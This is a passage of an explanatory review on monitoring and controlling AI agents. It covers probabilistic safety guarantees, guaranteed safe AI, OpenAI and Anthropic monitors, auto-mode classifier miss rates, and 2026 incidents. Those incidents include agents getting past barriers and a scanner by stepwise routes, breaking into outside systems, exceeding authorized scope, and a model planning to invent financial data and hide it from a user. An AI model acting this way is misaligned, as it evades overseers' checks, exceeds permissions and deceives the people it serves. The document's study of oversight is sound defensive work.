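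The main objection is that these tasks already had a physical or financial quantity to measure. In the driving task, the margin was a distance in metres, and the text that ReGuard read stated the distance to each obstacle. The published version of *From Refusal to Recovery* calls this task a standard toy problem in control. The method predicts how a margin will change, but someone has to define the margin first. To apply it to misleading emails, the shop would need a measure of how misleading an email is and a simulator in which customers react as real ones do. The researchers acknowledge that many areas lack such simulators.

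ReGuard learns an approximation of V with no proven limit on its error, so its filter provides an estimate. Computing V exactly would give the filter a guarantee like the drone's.

### Markov chains learned from traces

Pro2Guard (2025), which AgentSpec's developers built with another colleague, predicts violations from past runs. Bensalem and colleagues describe it as using discrete-time Markov chains learned from data. A chain of this kind consists of states and a fixed probability for each move between them. The simplest way to estimate such a probability is to count:

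p(s → s′) = moves from s to s′ / all moves out of s

Suppose the shop counts what happened in old traces when customers cancelled a toaster that was still in the warehouse:

| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has asked to cancel | Shipment cancelled | 0.80 |
| Customer has asked to cancel | Refunded, awaiting dispatch | 0.20 |
| Refunded, awaiting dispatch | Shipment cancelled | 0.50 |
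| Refunded, awaiting dispatch | Refunded and shipped | 0.10 |
| Refunded, awaiting dispatch | No change, because the agent does something else first | 0.40 |

Let h be the probability that a toaster awaiting dispatch after a refund eventually ships. It ships at the next step with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.4 nothing changes and the risk is h again:

h = 0.1 + 0.4h, so h = 0.1/0.6 ≈ 16.7%

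At the start of the conversation, the risk is 0.2 × 16.7% ≈ 3.3%. If the shop sets a 10% threshold, the monitor lets the conversation begin but intervenes when the agent proposes to refund before cancelling.

The shield described earlier would forbid this refund even if the warehouse shipped early only once a year. A monitor based on the chain takes into account how often the violation happens, so it interferes less and doesn't need a complete model of the warehouse, but it allows some risk. If the shop tolerated a 9% risk on each of 400 cancellations, it would ship about 36 refunded toasters.

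Pro2Guard's risk estimates come with a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". A guarantee of this kind states that an estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. By a standard formula, getting one probability right to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 738

independent observations. Even then, the true chance of shipping at each step could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If the chance of no change stays at 0.4, h is between 8% and 25%, so the shop can't be sure which side of its 10% threshold the risk is on. An accuracy of one percentage point takes about 18,400 observations.

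The guarantee also assumes that future runs come from the same process as the recorded ones, and that only the current state affects what happens next. Either assumption could fail in the shop. If a van leaves at 5:00 p.m., a refund at 4:55 is much riskier than one at 9:00 a.m., but the chain treats them as the same state. A new version of the model can change how often the agent refunds first. The monitor's interventions also lead to conversations that the old traces don't contain.

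Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard PAC theory doesn't directly apply to language-model agents because each step depends on the preceding context and the same instruction can produce different plans. The second reason is weak, since dice throws also vary, yet they are independent. Whole conversations with different customers may be close to independent even though the steps within each one are not. The shop could therefore estimate more reliably how many complete runs end badly, but it would no longer get a warning partway through a run.

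Pro2Guard's guarantee covers the accuracy of its risk estimate, relative to the process that produced the traces. It doesn't guarantee that any particular run will be safe.

### Three layers of contracts

Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing the monitor's job according to when the necessary information becomes available. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot in a care home to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting. Three layers check its work:

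- The intent layer examines the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
- The environment layer checks the surroundings against the conditions for which engineers have approved the robot. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so this layer removes the visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so it sets a speed limit.
- The dynamics layer controls the movement itself, for example with barrier functions. When a resident steps into the corridor, it stops the robot.

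The dynamics layer can also send information back up to the environment layer. For example, if somebody has rearranged the furniture in Room 18, it sends that information up, and the robot may need a new plan.

Each layer has a contract with an assumption A and a guarantee Γ. If A is true, Γ is true with some probability p. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. For instance, the dynamics layer may assume that the robot stays below the speed limit set by the environment layer.

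### From three figures to one

Suppose each layer has a figure of 0.9. What this implies for the whole system depends on how the engineers measured it.

If the figures are conditional, each layer's success rate covers only the runs in which the earlier layers succeeded. Of 1,000 runs, 900 then satisfy the intent layer's guarantee, 810 also satisfy the environment layer's, and 729 satisfy all three:

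P(safe) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

This calculation doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because the conditional figures already include any connection between their failures.

If the engineers measured each layer separately over all runs, each layer fails in 100 runs out of 1,000. In the worst case these are 300 different runs, so

P(safe) ≥ 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.7

In the best case, all three layers fail in the same 100 runs, and 90% of runs are safe. The share of safe runs could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the separate figures for each layer aren't enough to narrow that range.

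Both results are poor for a robot that works around frail people. To reach 99% overall with equal conditional probabilities of success, each layer could fail in only about one run in 300. The system is also never safer than its weakest layer, however good the others are.

Bensalem and colleagues offer another formula that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the 0.7. They call the result a lower bound, but it can exceed the true value. In their example it gives 0.830, while the exact value from the same figures is 0.826. The error can be much larger. If three layers with figures of 0.9 always fail together, the formula gives 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 = 1, which would mean perfect safety, although one run in ten is unsafe. Layers that share a language model are especially likely to fail together, so the formula is unsuitable as a safety floor.

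The proposal has not been tested in experiments, and the probabilities in its care-home example are illustrative. They are also not fully consistent, since two calculations that should both give the exact probability of safety give 0.826 and 0.857. The contracts would provide a probabilistic guarantee if the layers' figures were correct, but nobody yet has a reliable way to obtain those figures for a language-model agent. Replacing the model would also mean measuring them again.

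Bensalem and colleagues also want a small violation of an assumption to weaken the guarantee only a little. This requires measuring the distance between two behaviours, and they concede that nobody has a way to do that for the meanings a language model works with. The contracts therefore don't provide the missing measure of how far an agent has strayed from good advice.

### Whether one layer can ever be enough

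The paper's boldest claim is that a single layer of enforcement is "categorically insufficient" for language-model agents, because some conditions can't be checked in advance. No check can establish that Room 15 is still open until the robot has set off, or that nobody will step out until it has entered the corridor. A check made only at the start therefore can't cover the environment or the movement, however sophisticated it is.

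This is a convincing argument for checking more than once, but a weaker one for three separate components. In an appendix, Bensalem and colleagues say they don't claim a single layer is logically impossible. Their proof starts by requiring that there be a check of intent before the run, a check of the environment once the robot has observed it, and a check of the movement while it happens. In their terms, a single program that does all three counts as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so the requirements already contain most of the conclusion.

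They want visible boundaries so that an auditor can test each layer separately and find out which one failed. A single program could provide much of this benefit by logging three separate verdicts.

The proof also assumes that something can go wrong during the movement, after the environment has passed its check. This is true of a robot in a corridor, but a £45 refund executes in one step, so the dynamics layer would have nothing to control. The shop still needs to check the agent's intent and the current order record, which a single monitor can do just before the call.

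### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most ambitious proposal. They want safety-critical AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that anyone can check that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

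The AI system can be a black box, as in Simplex, because its output must pass the verifier before it affects the world. The verifier might produce a formal proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The definition also allows estimates that become accurate with unlimited computing time, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require at least a known limit on the error after a finite time.

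For the shop, the specification could be that refunds on an order never exceed the price paid. The world model would describe how each call changes the total refunded, including the automatic £45 payment when the agent marks an order "returned". The verifier would reject a plan that both marks the kettle "returned" and refunds it directly. Unlike a rule against misleading the customer, this rule doesn't require a model of her.

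Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The shield treats the warehouse in the same way. The set is hard to choose because the proof doesn't cover any behaviour left out of it, such as a customer misreading an email, but hardly any email will pass verification if the set includes every possible reaction.

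### When the world model is wrong

The proof describes the model, so the real system can still fail if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model is wrong with probability ε = 0.001 at each step, it supports a guarantee of only (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% over n = 1,000 steps. The true figure may be much higher, because many model errors cause no harm. A 90% guarantee over the same number of steps would require an error rate of at most about one in 9,500 steps.

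As with the three layers, the guarantee depends on how the error rate is defined. The formula holds if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has made no errors so far. If 0.001 is only each step's error rate across all runs, the errors could all fall in different runs. The guaranteed minimum probability of an error-free run over 1,000 steps is then 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0.

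The agent's choices can also increase the model's error rate. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that planning can favour actions whose results a learned model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the shop's model omits the automatic payment for returned orders. An agent that looks for the cheapest way to settle complaints would keep marking orders "returned", because in the model this costs nothing. An error rate measured on ordinary conversations would greatly underestimate how often the model is wrong when this agent uses it.

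Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest watching during the run for signs that the world model is inaccurate. The shop could predict its bank balance after every call and compare the prediction with the real balance. If the model predicts no payment but £45 leaves the account, the monitor stops the agent. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so they also want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

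This monitoring limits the damage from a wrong model but can't prevent the first unpredicted loss, because the £45 is already gone when the monitor detects it. It also works only for things that the model predicts and the shop measures, such as a bank balance, and not for a customer's false belief about her warranty. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This reduces n, so (1 − ε)ⁿ is larger for each period, but the risk still adds up over many periods.

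### Critics and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the criticism that the world is too complicated to model and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

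The last reply is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't show that the models will be accurate enough for a useful proof. The reply about dangerous AI systems is less convincing, because a capable system may predict people well using billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Such a model isn't a trustworthy basis for verification.

A co-author of the paper later answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which treats Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantial critiques. In the discussion under the reply, one critic asked how anyone could construct a complete set of human reactions, and how a specification could rule out an AI system exploiting human psychology. This seems to be the strongest objection for agents that talk to people,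 because the proof depends on that set.

A proof relative to a world model doesn't cover errors in the model, and the runtime monitor is there to detect them. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That criticism would be fair only to someone who claimed an unconditional guarantee.

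Critics have also accused supporters of promising a 0% failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the approach doesn't depend on eliminating failure, because the specification may allow a small probability of harm. The definition in the 2024 paper supports his reply.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. The original plan included specialized AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools, and demonstrations with quantitative safety guarantees in real physical settings.

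ARIA has since moved away from building the specialized AI systems and cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects will run to completion. One first-round project models pharmaceutical supply chains, and its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. In May 2026 ARIA published a new plan that focuses on open-source tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software, with cybersecurity as the main application. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, directs the programme.

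ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. The programme had hoped to show that people could use powerful AI through a restricted channel with safety guarantees, which would be much less risky than general-purpose chat. This made sense only if developers might keep the riskiest models from becoming openly available, and ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. The change makes a large physical demonstration less likely in the near future, so the main claim of guaranteed safe AI remains mostly untested in physical settings. ARIA's explanation doesn't imply that verified world models failed a test.

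The new focus avoids the hardest modelling problem. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, including code on millions of Android devices. For this, the world model mainly has to describe what an attacker can do and how a programming language and a processor behave, and engineers can specify a language's behaviour precisely. The projects' targets include software that confines AI agents, which could give a monitor a boundary that the agent can't get around. Proving that the boundary holds would not show whether the emails an agent sends through it are honest.

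## Monitoring and intervention in deployed agents

The refund agent is a made-up example, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published a fair amount about how they monitor their real agents. Most of it concerns agents that write software or take security tests. Both companies are describing their own products and choose what to disclose, so their numbers warrant more scepticism than an independent study's.

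### Watching whole runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on one problem for very long periods and first tried internally. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for public entries. The model spent an hour getting past the barrier meant to stop it, then posted a public entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

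In another run, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task. A scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model then got around it through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to consider where a sequence of actions is leading as well as whether each action is allowed. The shop's £5 goodwill credits raise the same problem, but in OpenAI's case the monitor has no running total to check.

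OpenAI paused internal use of the model and later restored limited access with a new monitor, which reviews the entire trace and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user lets the model continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that everything they missed was low-severity, but it gives no catch rate. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. That case would count more heavily under Or's standard, which treats an unjustified action as a failure even if nothing goes wrong.

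A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a procedure for training runs and evaluations in which powerful models use tools:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the tool calls, the model's available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.
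3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the concern surfacing.
4. If a critical security boundary is probably involved, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Unclear cases therefore end in a pause, which is the safer default. If each stage takes the full 30 minutes, the agent can keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is fast enough to cut short an intrusion that lasts for days, but far too slow to stop a payment or an email. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

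Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, used in the company's own tests, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags a call, it blocks the call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It does so because, unlike a fixed drone controller, a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it may learn to evade the classifier.

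Human reviewers can also make a good monitor less effective. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet depend on the model's good behaviour.

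### How closely users watch

Outside the laboratories, the person supervising an agent is usually its user. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In early 2026, it asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn these requests off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users replacing step-by-step approval with active monitoring. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions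 were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons mostly concern the quality of the work, so the higher interruption rate is weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents that run on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. A language model classified each call separately, so the results can't capture harm that builds up over a sequence of calls.

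Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission requests switched off. The difference in approval rates suggests that users think harder about a plan than about each of many action requests. However, most requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate could be correct, and users may reject a plan simply because they would rather do the job another way.

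An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and at one point in each session the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier takes over the approvals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

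The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing to lose in the test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

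### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to approve an agent's actions. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder need no check, because reading changes nothing and developers can review and reverse the edits. The classifier checks most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

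A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the same call more carefully. Anthropic measured both on tool calls by its own employees:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Here "overeager" means that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The second stage removes most false alarms but misses more overeager actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This is a specification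 problem, because only a vague sentence limits the agent's authority.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user, or the run ends if no user is present. Sah and colleagues' test system instead let an action through after three refusals. If false alarms are independent and occur on 0.4% of checked actions, about 55% of runs with 200 such actions contain at least one, but each usually leads only to a retry.

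The share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

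The last result comes from an outside test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which attributes many of the misses to file edits that the classifier never checks. The tests also used different versions of the classifier. The testers chose cases where the right answer was unclear, so the 81% doesn't mean that auto mode misses most dangerous actions in ordinary use. But unclear authority also caused most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, so the figure is still relevant to real use.

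Evidence from real use favours auto mode but is hard to interpret, because users chose their own mode and those who chose auto mode may do different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against malicious instructions hidden in material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without a monitor, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. The effect was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where a comparable review mode in OpenAI's coding agent cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

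According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Incidents in 2026

The most serious failures happened in places the monitors didn't cover. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The Russian magazine Профиль reports in *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* that the agents obtained a limited set of data and several sets of credentials, and that some of the test's tasks were deliberately unsolvable.

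Besides shutting down the agents involved, OpenAI stopped every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported in late August that the largest planned training run was still on hold.

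Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and major training runs, and didn't monitor every run that used tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Because isolated agents should exchange none, a very simple monitor could have raised an alarm at the first message without having to understand it, provided it covered the channel the agents were using.

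OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, so the earliest breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards.

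Anthropic's prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The models may have believed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured, and a monitor can check whether the agent follows it. Evaluators should also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for forbidden routes when the permitted ones can't succeed.

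Anthropic responded by pausing external security evaluations of unreleased models, and it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both have since resumed, except in some training environments that still need review or a better classifier.

Developers don't always disclose agent misbehavior when they detect it. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this wasn't a security incident. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it. Outsiders therefore can't treat the date of an announcement as the date of detection.

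On 16 September, OpenAI published six further cases of AI misbehaviour, the earliest from October 2025, and promised regular reports. Under the new policy, an incident can qualify for disclosure without causing harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI warned that the cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

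Four days later, another OpenAI model gained internet access during training. OpenAI suspended training for the rest of the month, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). It then decided to train its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites, without live internet access. This makes the monitor's job easier, because a mistake in training is less likely to reach anyone outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden on a company doing this alone, since researchers might practically have to move into the data centres.

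OpenAI intervened before release with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a model is stronger than any response a runtime monitor can make, and it protects customers from the behaviour that the tests found. However, it depends on the tests resembling real use, and OpenAI's long-running model had misbehaved in ways that earlier tests missed.

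### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human control (Article 14) and monitoring after deployment (Article 72) for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) quotes Article 14's requirement that people be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button". People must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. A provider could probably satisfy Article 72 by analysing logs, without a monitor that blocks actions.

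The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so a shop's refund agent or an ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both articles even after those dates.

The Singapore Consensus is an agreement among researchers, companies and government institutes and has no legal force. Its companion report on agents comes closer to describing a runtime monitor. Under the report's principle of runtime assurance, an agent must continue to satisfy the properties validated before deployment, even as its memory and surroundings change. The monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's self-reports.

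Under the report's principle of interruptibility, people must be able at any point to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions, through controls that the agent can't tamper with. Developers should provide graded responses, from slowing the agent down to ending the run. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is also responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. Some effects can't be reversed, such as those of the contest entry and the shop's refunds.

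The two articles and the two principles set no numerical tolerance. Casper and Mindermann let whoever deploys the agent set the thresholds for intervention, in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. A shop could therefore follow both principles with a limit of three blocked calls or three hundred. The numbers in current use, such as Anthropic's 20 blocks per session and OpenAI's 30 minutes, are the companies' own choices, and neither company explains how it chose them.
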